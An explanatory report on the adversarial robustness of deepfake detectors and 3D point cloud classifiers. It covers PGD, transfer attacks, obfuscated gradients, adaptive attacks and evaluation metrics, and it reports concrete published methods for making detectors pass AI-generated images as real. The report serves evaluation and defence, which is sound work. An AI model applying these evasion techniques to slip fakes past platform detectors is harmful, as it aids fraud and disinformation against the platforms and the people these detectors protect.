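# Adversarial robustness of synthetic-media detectors and 3D point cloud classifiers

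## What are synthetic-media detectors, point cloud classifiers and adversarial inputs?

A synthetic-media detector is a model that estimates how likely it is that software generated or altered an image, video or recording. A point cloud classifier identifies the object, such as a chair or a car, that a set of points in 3D space represents. Both are usually neural networks, and a small, calculated change to an input can make either one misjudge it, even though a person would notice little or nothing. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, reproduces a well-known one, a photograph of a panda that a network labels a gibbon after faint noise is added. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to stay correct when someone deliberately makes such changes.

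### Who uses detectors

Platforms run detectors on what people upload. The music service Deezer labels fully AI-generated tracks and drops them from its recommendations. Wendel (2026) reports in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer detected more than 42 million such tracks between January 2025 and August 2026, and that nearly 90,000 now arrive every day. Up to 85% of the streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, so some uploaders have a financial reason to evade the detector. YouTube already helps artists find AI-generated videos that use their faces, and in December 2026 it began rolling out a scan for imitations of their singing voices, as Diab announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (2026).

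The UK Government is developing an evaluation framework for detectors to help police, industry and online platforms. *Deepfake detection technology* (2026), a study commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes the market as still at an early stage. CEPIC's summary of the study, *Deepfake detection in the UK*, reports that detectors are increasingly used in finance, media and law enforcement, and that their accuracy often drops well below laboratory figures.

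Some tools called detectors look for marks that were added to a file on purpose. TikTok's public checker, for example, looks for invisible watermarks and metadata that the apps of its parent company, ByteDance, put into the files they produce. Kitson (2026), in *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes*, notes that it can identify only content from those apps. Watermarking requires the cooperation of whoever made the generator. The detectors covered in this report don't need that cooperation because they look for traces that the generator left by accident.

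### The traces that detectors rely on

A generated image can look flawless and still differ statistically from a photograph. Many generators compute a small grid of values and enlarge it, which leaves a faint periodic pattern. This pattern appears as peaks in the image's frequency spectrum, which breaks the image down into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine ones (high frequencies). Ordinary operations such as JPEG compression, blurring and resizing weaken or remove these traces, according to *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026). The traces also vary with the generator. Early detectors learned the traces of generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family of generators. According to *Do Transformations Reveal the Truth?* (2026), those detectors do much worse on images from diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step.

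Newer detectors often put a simple classifier on top of a foundation model, a large network that has already learned general visual features from many images. To find out what these detectors respond to, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, took real photographs and had a diffusion model regenerate each one to varying depths. Most copies showed the same content as the original, but the detector's score moved towards "fake" as the depth increased. They swapped frequency bands between originals and copies and found that the cues the detector uses are mainly in the low-to-middle frequencies. This is consistent with these detectors working well on moderately compressed or resized images, since compression and resizing mostly damage fine detail.

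Other detectors depend heavily on one component of the generator. Many diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, which an autoencoder produces and later decodes. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) reports that one detector flagged 91% of real photographs as fake after they had passed through the autoencoder alone. Cozzolino and colleagues tested a foundation-model detector with the same kind of compression and decoding, and the share of real images it judged correctly fell only from 97.9% to 95.5%. Two detectors can therefore agree on most images while relying on different features. Neither of these detectors relies mainly on what the picture shows, which leaves an attacker room to change the verdict without changing the picture's visible content.

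### Scores, thresholds and errors

The model receives an image as a list of numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the list has 150,528 numbers. Pixel values range from 0 to 255 in the file, and the model usually works with them rescaled to between 0 and 1. One step on the original scale, called a gray level, is then 1/255.

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) defines a detector as a function *f* that takes the list *x* and returns a score between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the image is AI-generated. The operator chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every image whose score reaches it. A real image that it flags is a false alarm. The true-positive rate is the share of fakes that it flags. Lowering the threshold catches more fakes but causes more false alarms, so a true-positive rate means little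 without the false-alarm rate. *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%. That would be far too high for a large platform, since a million real images a day would produce 50,000 false alarms.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random fake above a random real item. Suppose two fakes score 0.9 and 0.6 and two real photographs score 0.7 and 0.2. The fake scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a fake and a photograph, so the AUROC is 0.75. At a threshold of 0.5, the same detector has a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 50%. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5, and an AUROC of 0 means that every fake scores below every real item. On unattacked images, good detectors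 come close to 1. Cozzolino and colleagues report an average of 0.988 over ten generators for a detector trained on the output of only one of them.

### Point clouds and their classification

A point cloud is an unordered set of 3D coordinates, typically sampled from the surface of an object by a laser scanner or a depth camera. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (Naderi and Bajić, 2023) lists self-driving cars, drones, robotics and healthcare among the fields that apply neural networks to 3D data. A point cloud classifier assigns each cloud one label from a fixed list. It computes a score for each label and picks the highest, so there is no threshold to set. An attacker may want one particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or any wrong label. This distinction doesn't apply to detectors, because they have only two possible answers.

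### The attacker's problem

Training adjusts a network's weights so as to lower its loss, a number that is large when the network is confidently wrong. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input so as to raise the loss. Eddoubi and colleagues state the problem this way:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; L(x+\delta,\, y,\, \theta)$$

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its true label, θ the weights of the model and δ the change. The condition under the maximum is the budget, which lets no value change by more than ε. The usual loss for a fake image is −ln *f*(*x*), which is 0.03 when the detector gives the fake a score of 0.97 and 2.5 when the score falls to 0.08. Raising the loss on a fake therefore lowers its score, which is evasion. For a real image the loss is −ln(1 − *f*(*x*)), and raising it raises the score until the detector flags the image as fake, which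 is framing.

Changing each value by one gray level can affect a model's output because the small effects add up. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a linear score, *w*·*x* + *b*, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Subtracting ε from every input with a positive weight and adding ε to every input with a negative weight lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights.

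Take 150,528 inputs, a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and a budget of one gray level. The shift is 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. A detector of this type turns its linear score *z* into a probability with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), so a verdict of 97% "fake" corresponds to a linear score of about 3.5. Subtract 5.9 and the result is about −2.4, which the logistic function turns into 8%. (The sum assumes that no pixel is already at pure black or pure white, where it could move in only one direction.)

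Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the score because the increases and decreases it causes largely cancel. If every weight had a magnitude of exactly 0.01 and each input moved one gray level up or down at random, the linear score would typically shift by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than under the calculated change. A detector that withstands random noise can therefore still be fooled by an attack that is no larger.

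Goodfellow and colleagues believed that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, because they behave too much like linear models, but later evidence is less supportive. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks along straight lines leading away from an input and found more departures from linearity in the adversarial direction than in random ones. The sum above still shows that many tiny changes can add up. In a deep network, however, the best direction changes as the input moves, so an attack works better if it recalculates the direction along the way.

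### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, does that. It is the standard attack in both fields, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the account of it that later work builds on. One update is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

and the attack runs as follows.

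1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For every pixel value, it gives the direction in which a small change would raise the loss, and how steeply.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the budget (the Π in the formula): any value that has strayed more than ε from the original returns to the limit. Values also have to stay within the valid pixel range.
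5. Compute a new gradient at the new image, and repeat.

Mavali and colleagues use a budget of 8 gray levels and take ten steps of 2 levels each. A value that always moves in the same direction reaches its limit after four steps. The other six can still change the image, since the gradient may change sign for some values as the rest of the image changes. With a single step of size ε, the procedure becomes the fast gradient sign method, introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues. This method is exact for a linear model.

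PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst possible change. To see how much it might miss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs produced different changes with very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their networks classified small images, including handwritten digits, so the conjecture is only a reasonable starting point for other models.

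### Access and transfer

Computing the gradient requires the model's weights, which a white-box attacker has and a black-box attacker lacks. Anyone can get the weights of a detector whose developers have published it, but the weights of a commercial service's model are usually private. A black-box attacker can still estimate the gradient by querying the model with slightly different versions of an image and observing how its answers change, though the operator may notice the repeated queries.

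The other way to attack a black-box model relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example computed on one model to fool another. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) attributes much of the recent interest in transfer to its use in black-box attacks. The attacker runs PGD on a surrogate, a model they do have, and submits only the finished image to the target. Success depends on how similar the two models are. To depend less on the target's similarity to any one surrogate, Eddoubi and colleagues average the loss over several, which favours changes that exploit shared weaknesses.

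### Two kinds of defence

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues write it as a minimum over the weights of a maximum over the changes:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

For each batch of examples, PGD searches for the most damaging changes to the inputs, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered inputs. The symbol 𝔼 denotes the average over the data. This method takes a lot of computation because every training step includes a multi-step attack, and it protects the network only partially. Under the strongest attacks they tested, Mądry and colleagues' best networks were 89% accurate on handwritten digits but only 46% accurate on small colour photographs.

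Purification cleans the input before it reaches the model and leaves the model unchanged. An image can be compressed or regenerated with another model, while a point cloud can be cleaned by deleting points that lie unusually far from their neighbours. Cleaning is meant to remove the attacker's calculated change but keep the content, on the assumption that the change is more fragile. An attacker who knows about the cleaning step can include it in the calculation and look for a change that survives, which is called an adaptive attack. Cleaning can also remove the traces that detectors rely on, because these are fragile too.

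### Why the two fields belong together

The attacker's problem is not specific to images. For a point cloud, the input is a list of coordinates instead of pixel values, and the gradient shows which way to shift each point. Adversarial training also applies to point clouds, but the idea of a small change does not carry over from images.

Each value in an image has a fixed place in a grid, and limiting changes to a few gray levels per value is a reasonable first guess at what people will overlook. A point cloud has no grid, and the distance a point moves doesn't determine how noticeable the change is. A point can slide far along a flat tabletop without altering the shape, but if it moves the same distance away from the surface, it is visibly out of place. An attacker can also add or remove points, so that the original and altered clouds no longer match point for point. Researchers therefore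 also use distances between whole sets of points.

Point clouds also usually contain fewer numbers than images. A cloud of 1,024 points, a common size in research, contains 3,072 numbers, while a 224-by-224 image contains 49 times as many. By the linear argument, with weights of similar size, each coordinate in the cloud would have to move 49 times as far as each pixel value to shift the score by the same amount. Naderi and Bajić hold that images are typically the easier target because their input space is smaller, but it does not appear to be smaller at these sizes.

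## How is robustness tested, and how can a test mislead?

A robustness figure describes how one model performs against one kind of attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise researchers to state the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities before testing a defence. If a developer does not specify these, no experiment can refute the claim of robustness, because the developer can dismiss any successful attack as one the defence was not meant to stop.

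### What a robustness figure depends on

The first choice in a robustness test is how much access the attacker has. Carlini and colleagues recommend an attacker who knows everything about the model and its defence, except for secrets that the defender can easily replace, such as new random numbers drawn for each input. A model that withstands this attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse doesn't hold. Mavali and colleagues chose a black-box attacker, the kind that a commercial service usually faces, so their figures measure only what an outsider can do.

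A badly tuned attack can make a detector look more robust than it is. Eddoubi and colleagues ran ten-step PGD with a budget of 8 gray levels and varied only the step size. Steps of about 2.5 gray levels reduced the detectors' AUROC by an average of 64.8% of its original value, while steps of about 13 gray levels reduced it by only 40.1%.

Both of these groups also alter both fakes and real photographs before they compute the AUROC, although someone hiding a fake usually can't alter other people's photographs. Suppose a detector scores a fake at 0.9 and a photograph at 0.2, and an attack can move either score by 0.4. Evasion (making the fake look real) lowers the fake's score to 0.5, which is still above the photograph's 0.2. Framing (making the photograph look fake) raises the photograph's score to 0.6, which is still below the fake's 0.9. Doing both puts the photograph above the fake, at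 0.6 against 0.5. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of AI-generated political video, reports evasion and framing separately.

Cakiroglu and colleagues also found that published detectors with a threshold meant to flag 5% of real clips flagged 10.6% to 15.1% of real political footage. For the attack tests, they therefore set thresholds that flagged 5% of the benchmark's own real clips. This makes the detectors comparable, but a deployed detector would keep its old, lower threshold, which makes it harder for an attacker to pass off a fake as real and easier to get a real clip flagged as fake.

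Finally, the attacker has to save the altered input as a file. PGD computes changes in fractions of a gray level, but ordinary image files store only whole levels, so rounding can undo part of a small change. Cakiroglu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the saved clip crosses the threshold. Eddoubi and colleagues used larger budgets, 8 to 32 gray levels, and saving their images as PNG files changed the AUROC by at most 0.01.

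Platforms also compress uploads, and testing whether an attack survives compression requires a control. Against one video detector, STREAM, 74% of evasions survived re-encoding at a common default setting. But re-encoding alone also made the detector miss 19% of the same clips when they had not been attacked, so the 74% can't all be attributed to the attack.

### Hidden gradients

When a PGD attack fails, the model may be robust, or the gradient may be useless to the attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed how often researchers had mistaken useless gradients for robustness.

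A defence might round every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the image to the detector. A tiny change to a pixel value usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a small increase to a value just below a rounding boundary changes the rounded value by 16, so adversarial examples still exist even though PGD can't find them.

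Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real rounding step *g* on the way to the score. When it computes the gradient, it pretends that *g* returns its input unchanged:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

The result is slightly wrong at every step but usually good enough over many steps. They describe three causes of hidden gradients, including rounding, and a remedy for each.

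| Cause | Why PGD fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A step without a useful derivative, such as rounding | The gradient is zero, missing or wrong | Replace the step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient (BPDA) |
| Random changes to the input or network | One random draw gives a misleading gradient | Average the gradient over many draws (expectation over transformation) |
| A long chain of computations, such as repeated cleaning | The gradient shrinks to nothing or grows out of control | Search over inputs that the cleaning leaves unchanged |

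"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences presented at a leading 2018 conference as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The paper's new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partially, reducing four to 0% accuracy. Adversarial training was one of the two defences without hidden gradients, and the accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had reported for it held up.

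Detectors can hide gradients by accident. Some video detectors read motion vectors, which a video codec uses to record where each block of pixels came from in the previous frame. The codec picks each vector by a search, so a vector stays the same under tiny changes to the video and then jumps. Cakiroglu and colleagues attacked these detectors both through smooth approximations of the codec and by trial and error through the codec itself. They counted a clip as broken if either method worked. Deleting outlying points from a point cloud can also block gradients, because each point is either kept or removed.

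Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- An attack with one step works better than one with many.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box attack.
- An attack with an unlimited budget still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

Cakiroglu and colleagues used large budgets to check their own detector, Tau-Anchor. On one general video benchmark, PGD hid 97% of the attacked fakes at 16 gray levels and all of them at 32, so the gradient was usable. Passing such checks is reassuring but proves little. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have wrongly treated the five signs as a conclusive test, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the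 network.

### Adaptive attacks

To build an adaptive attack, the tester asks why standard attacks fail against the defence and finds a way round the obstacle, as BPDA does for rounding. Carlini and colleagues see very little value in testing against an attacker who is unaware of the defence.

An adaptive attack is a good test of a defence only if the attacker tries hard to break it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had already tested them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and they conclude that such testing can't be automated. Developers are also poorly placed to test their own defences because they have just spent months trying to make attacks fail.

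### What APGD and Square add

Automated attacks can still catch common mistakes. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its step size automatically. It starts with steps of twice the perturbation budget to explore widely. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it returns to the best input found so far.

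They also found a fault in the usual loss. For a fake, the gradient of −ln *f*(*x*) is proportional to 1 − *f*(*x*). If a detector's linear score is 18, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds *f*(*x*) to exactly 1, and the gradient becomes zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so it can work with a tiny gradient but not with zero. Multiplying a detector's linear score by 1,000 would therefore make it look robust without changing any of its classifications at a threshold of 0.5.

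Their replacement loss divides the gap between the correct label's score and the highest wrong label's score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all scores by a constant doesn't change the loss. It needs at least three labels, so it suits point cloud classifiers but not detectors. Against a detector, PGD can follow the gradient of the linear score directly, as Cakiroglu and colleagues do.

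Changing the attack's loss lowered accuracy more than adapting its step size did. Across 43 image classifiers, average accuracy with the usual loss was 54.8% under the best fixed-step PGD attack and 54.0% under APGD, which adapts the step size. With the new loss, average accuracy was 50.5% under PGD and 48.5% under APGD.

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a random search that uses only the model's scores, not its gradients. The search starts by shifting the colour values in each one-pixel-wide vertical stripe of the image up or down by the full budget. It then picks a square at a random position, pushes each colour channel inside it to the upper or lower limit of the budget, and queries the model. It keeps the change if the score moves towards a misclassification. The squares get smaller as the search goes on.

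Square doesn't use gradients, so a defence can't stop it by hiding them. But it has almost nothing to compare when a service returns only "real" or "fake", and Carlini and colleagues note that randomised models often defeat attacks of this kind.

Different attacks break different inputs, so a test should count an input as broken if any attack succeeds on it. If two attacks each break a different half of the fakes, each has a success rate of 50%, but someone who tries both breaks them all. Croce and Hein combined four attacks (two versions of APGD, Square and one other) into a package called AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 published models. It brought accuracy under attack below the reported figure for all but two. They present it as a minimum test for new defences, which fits Tramèr and colleagues' finding that no standard package is enough.

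### Two meanings of attack success rate

Eddoubi and colleagues define attack success rate as the relative drop in AUROC:

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{attacked}}}{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{clean}}}$$

Mavali and colleagues reject the term "attack success rate" because it doesn't distinguish a powerful attack from a detector that was already weak. They instead report an "AUROC drop ratio", calculated with the same formula. If an attack lowers a detector's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.5, which is equivalent to guessing, the ratio is only 49%. A ratio of 100% requires a fully reversed ranking, with every real item rated more likely to be fake than every fake one. A ratio of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half the fakes escaped detection.

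Attack success rate can also mean the share of fakes flagged before the attack that the detector misses after it. This definition is easier to picture, but it leaves out the fakes the detector had already missed. Suppose two detectors with the same false-alarm rate each face 1,000 fakes.

| | Flagged before attack | Flagged after attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 400 | 300 | 25% |
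| Detector B | 900 | 450 | 50% |

The attack succeeds twice as often against detector B, but B still catches 150 more fakes than detector A, so an operator should pick B. The success rate alone would suggest A, which looks robust partly because it flags so few fakes even before the attack.

A similar reversal appears in *CivicBench*, between two detectors built by the same method on different robust encoders (feature extractors already trained to resist attacks). Under attack at 2 gray levels, the share of fakes flagged fell from 38.1% to 16.4% for the first detector and from 18.2% to 13.0% for the second. The attack success rate was 57% against the first and 29% against the second, yet the first still caught slightly more fakes, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Cakiroglu and colleagues avoid the problem by reporting the true-positive rate under evasion, which is the original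 true-positive rate multiplied by the share of attacked fakes that stay flagged.

### How visible is the change?

A limit on how much each pixel value may change is a poor measure of what a person sees. Faint noise that disappears in grass can stand out in a clear sky. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many values by far more than a small limit allows, yet the photograph looks the same. Carlini and colleagues accept that such limits represent real attackers poorly, but defend them as a minimum test because a model that fails within a small limit will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom.

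Researchers therefore add measures of distortion. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) compares the largest possible pixel value with the root-mean-square change, in decibels:

$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 20 \log_{10} \frac{255}{\text{root-mean-square change in gray levels}}$$

A higher peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) means a smaller change. If every value moves by 1 gray level, the PSNR is 48.1 dB, and at 8 gray levels it is 30.1 dB. Successful evasions at 1 gray level in *CivicBench* had a median PSNR of 51.1 dB, which corresponds to changing about half of the values. PSNR doesn't depend on where the changes are in the image. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows, and identical images score 1. Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the features that a neural network extracts from the two images, and identical images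 score 0.

In tests by Mavali and colleagues at the same budget of 8 gray levels, average PSNR ranged from 31.6 dB for the most effective attack to 49.5 dB for the least effective. Eddoubi and colleagues measured an average SSIM of 0.85 at 8 gray levels and 0.47 at 32, while LPIPS rose from 0.09 to 0.40. They decline to call even their smallest changes imperceptible, because neither measure has a cut-off at which people stop noticing changes. Showing that a change is imperceptible would require a test with human viewers.

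### Random noise as a control

Even random noise can harm a detector, so Eddoubi and colleagues compared it with attacks under the same perturbation budgets. Random noise reduced the AUROC by 9.8% to 15.9%, while the attacks' calculated changes reduced it by 64.8% to 86.8%. Most of the attacks' damage therefore came from the calculation.

Carlini and colleagues instead use random noise to check the attack itself. They suggest trying random noise at least 10,000 times per input. If some tries succeed where PGD fails, PGD is not working properly.

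### What a fixed test set can show

Computing attacks for every new detector takes time and expertise, so some researchers publish ready-made adversarial examples. *RAID*, the dataset of Eddoubi and colleagues, contains 216,000 of them, computed against seven detectors. A developer can run a new detector on these images without calculating any gradients. A detector that does badly is not robust, since even images made to fool other detectors fool it.

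Doing well on a published set of attacked images is weaker evidence about a detector's robustness than doing badly. In one study, a detector kept an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94 on images altered to fool any of three other detectors, all built on the foundation model CLIP. When the researchers attacked it directly at the same budget, its AUROC was 0.00. The first test alone would have made it seem almost immune. A published set can also become less useful over time, because developers can train on it, and a detector may then learn to resist little beyond those particular changes.

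Eddoubi and colleagues describe *RAID* as a necessary test but not a sufficient one. The same limit applies to any list of attacks, however long. An attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to rule out all of them, including those nobody has invented yet.

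## What can an attacker do who has the image detector in hand?

Anyone who has a detector's weights can calculate which changes to an image will lower its score. Every detector discussed below lost most or all of its ability to tell fakes from photographs when researchers made such changes, usually of a few gray levels or less.

### The attacks of 2020

Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, attacked one of the best detectors of the time. Its developers had trained a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on 720,000 images, half of them real and half from a single GAN, ProGAN. The detector also recognised images from ten other generators with an AUROC of about 0.95, which blurring or JPEG compression barely lowered. Carlini and Farid tried several ways of making it classify 10,000 fake images, each 224 by 224 pixels, as real.

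They began by looking for the smallest change that works. The attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2 + c\, f(x+\delta)$$

where ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes and *c* sets how much the detector's score counts against the size of the change. At a threshold with 5% false alarms, a change of size 0.02 hid half of the fakes and a change of size 0.1 hid 99.9% of them. Spread evenly over the image, 0.02 comes to about a hundredth of a gray level per value. Saving the image as an ordinary file rounds such a change away, so the result shows how fragile the detector is but gives an attacker nothing to use.

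A second version of the attack changes pixel values by at most one whole gray level, so the changes survive when the image is saved, and it alters as few pixels as possible. After each run, it restores the least-changed pixels to their original values, freezes them and starts again. Changing 1% of the pixels (about 500) made half of the fakes pass as real. Changing 4% worked for 89.7% of them, and 11% was enough for nearly all. Getting half of the real images classified as fake was harder and required changing almost 7% of the pixels. Carlini and Farid also tried the method on a detector that looks for frequency traces and identifies the generator. Changing half of the pixels by one gray level cut its true-positive rate on ProGAN images from 99% to 0%.

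The paper's best-known result comes from an attack that, like PGD, limits the change to each pixel to one gray level and lowers the detector's score as far as possible. Changing 40% of the pixels reduced the ResNet-50 detector's AUROC from 0.966 to 0.27, and changing every pixel reduced it to 0.0005. Computing these changes took less than a tenth of a second per image.

An attacker can also prepare a single change in advance and reuse it on any fake. Carlini and Farid optimised a 24-by-24-pixel patch of noise on 5,000 images and then pasted it onto others, which lowered the detector's AUROC from 0.966 to 0.085. The patch is plainly visible, though it covers only about 1% of the image. They also found a less conspicuous reusable change using StyleGAN, a face generator that takes one input for broad attributes, such as pose and hair colour, and another for small ones, such as freckles. They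 searched for one setting of the small attributes that makes the detector classify a face as real whatever its broad attributes are. This lowered the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.17, and the faces looked as realistic as before.

All of these attacks need the detector's weights. To test an attack without them, Carlini and Farid trained a smaller detector of their own as a surrogate. It was worse than the target, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.96, but fakes altered by one gray level to fool the surrogate lowered the target's AUROC to 0.22. Both detectors were trained on images from the same generator, ProGAN, which probably helped the attack.

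Fooling the detector took roughly a tenth of the change needed to fool networks that classify ordinary objects in images of the same size. Carlini and Farid averaged the changes over 2,000 fakes and saw a regular pattern aligned with the 8-by-8 blocks that JPEG compression uses. They suspected, but did not confirm, that the detector had partly learned a compression artefact in its training data. If so, some of what the attack disguised was unrelated to how the images were made.

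They also point out that some attackers need no calculation. In their example, a high-school student invented a congressional candidate, and Twitter verified the candidate's account. Any plausible face would have worked for that account. An attacker like this would have to upload ten different faces on average to get one past a detector that catches 90% of fakes. Someone faking a specific event has fewer suitable images to choose from.

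### Results on newer detectors

Detectors have improved since 2020 at recognising images from unfamiliar generators, but not at withstanding this kind of attack. Eddoubi and colleagues attacked seven detectors with ten-step PGD, using 1,000 real images and 1,000 from each of four generators. The table gives the AUROC before the attack and at three budgets.

| Detector | No attack | 8 gray levels | 16 gray levels | 32 gray levels |
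|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, the design that Carlini and Farid attacked | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A modified version that preserves more fine detail | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CLIP with a simple classifier on top | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| ConvNeXt, trained with reconstructed images | 0.94 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| CLIP, using its intermediate layers as well | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
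| Classifier of 9-by-9-pixel patches | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| CLIP, trained with reconstructed images | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

At 16 gray levels, five of the seven detectors fell to 0.00 and the other two to 0.03 and 0.05. Neither the architecture nor the accuracy on unattacked images made much difference.

The CLIP detector with intermediate layers seems to do slightly better as the budget grows, with its score rising from 0.03 to 0.07. This can't be real robustness, because any change allowed at 8 gray levels is also allowed at 32, so the best possible attack never gets weaker with a larger budget. PGD must have missed more effective changes at the larger budgets, where its steps were three times as long.

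The values are near 0 because Eddoubi and colleagues attack both classes, lowering every fake's score and raising every photograph's score until the fakes score below the photographs. The operator can't fix this by reversing the detector's verdicts, because the detector still ranks unattacked images correctly.

An AUROC of 0 also doesn't prove that the fakes escape detection. If an attack moved every fake to 0.6 and every photograph to 0.7, the ranking would be reversed, but a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would still flag all the fakes. Carlini and Farid's AUROC of 0.0005 is more informative because they altered only the fakes. An attacked fake outscored an untouched real image in only one of every 2,000 pairs.

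*Detection of AI Generated Images Using Combined Uncertainty Measures* (2025) avoids the ambiguity by counting errors separately for fakes and photographs. It tests a ResNet-50 trained on images from Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator. A PGD attack with a budget of 0.01 (at most 2.6 gray levels) cut the detector's accuracy from 99.8% to 35.5%. Of 8,000 fakes, 7,937 passed as real, compared with 19 before the attack. Of 8,000 photographs, only 2,391 were labeled fake. Framing was therefore harder than evasion here too, but part of the gap may come from a weak attack. The number of framed photographs dropped to 1,508 when the budget rose to 0.05, and a good attack would frame at least as many with a larger budget.

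*Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (2026) reports that five detectors failed similarly under attacks of 8 gray levels, again on both real and fake images. Three could no longer separate real images from fake ones, and the other two misclassified nearly everything.

### Detectors without a trained classifier

Every detector discussed so far is a network trained to tell real images from fake ones. Another family has no such network, so it isn't obvious what an attacker would compute a gradient of. These detectors pass an image through a diffusion model's autoencoder, which compresses it into a latent and then reconstructs it, and they flag the image if the reconstruction is too close to the original.

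Ricker, Lukovnikov and Fischer (2024), in *AEROBLADE*, introduced the simplest version. Its score is the reconstruction error

$$\Delta(x) = \min_i \; d\big(x,\; D_i(E_i(x))\big)$$

Here *E* is the encoder, *D* is the decoder and *d* is the LPIPS distance. The detector tries several autoencoders and keeps the smallest error, because the image's generator is unknown. Unlike the scores above, a low error means "fake".

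The decoder can produce only a limited range of images. A generated image came from a decoder, so it already lies within that range, and encoding and decoding it leaves it almost unchanged. A photograph usually lies outside the range, so the autoencoder returns the closest image it can produce and loses some fine detail. At a 5% false alarm rate, AEROBLADE flagged between 96.3% and 99.9% of the images from each of seven generators. Three of these were versions of Midjourney, whose autoencoder is secret, but Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder worked nearly as well on their images as a matching one would.

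Plain images are a weak spot, because an empty sky or a black background is easy to reconstruct whether or not it is real. Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *HFI*, correct for this by subtracting the error of a blurred copy, *F*(*x*):

$$\mathrm{HFI}(x) = d\big(x,\; D(E(x))\big) - d\big(F(x),\; D(E(F(x)))\big)$$

Blurring removes fine detail but hardly changes a plain background, so the background's share of the error largely cancels. On GenImage, a benchmark with eight generators, this raised the average AUROC from 0.928 to 0.959 when both methods used Stable Diffusion 1.4's autoencoder.

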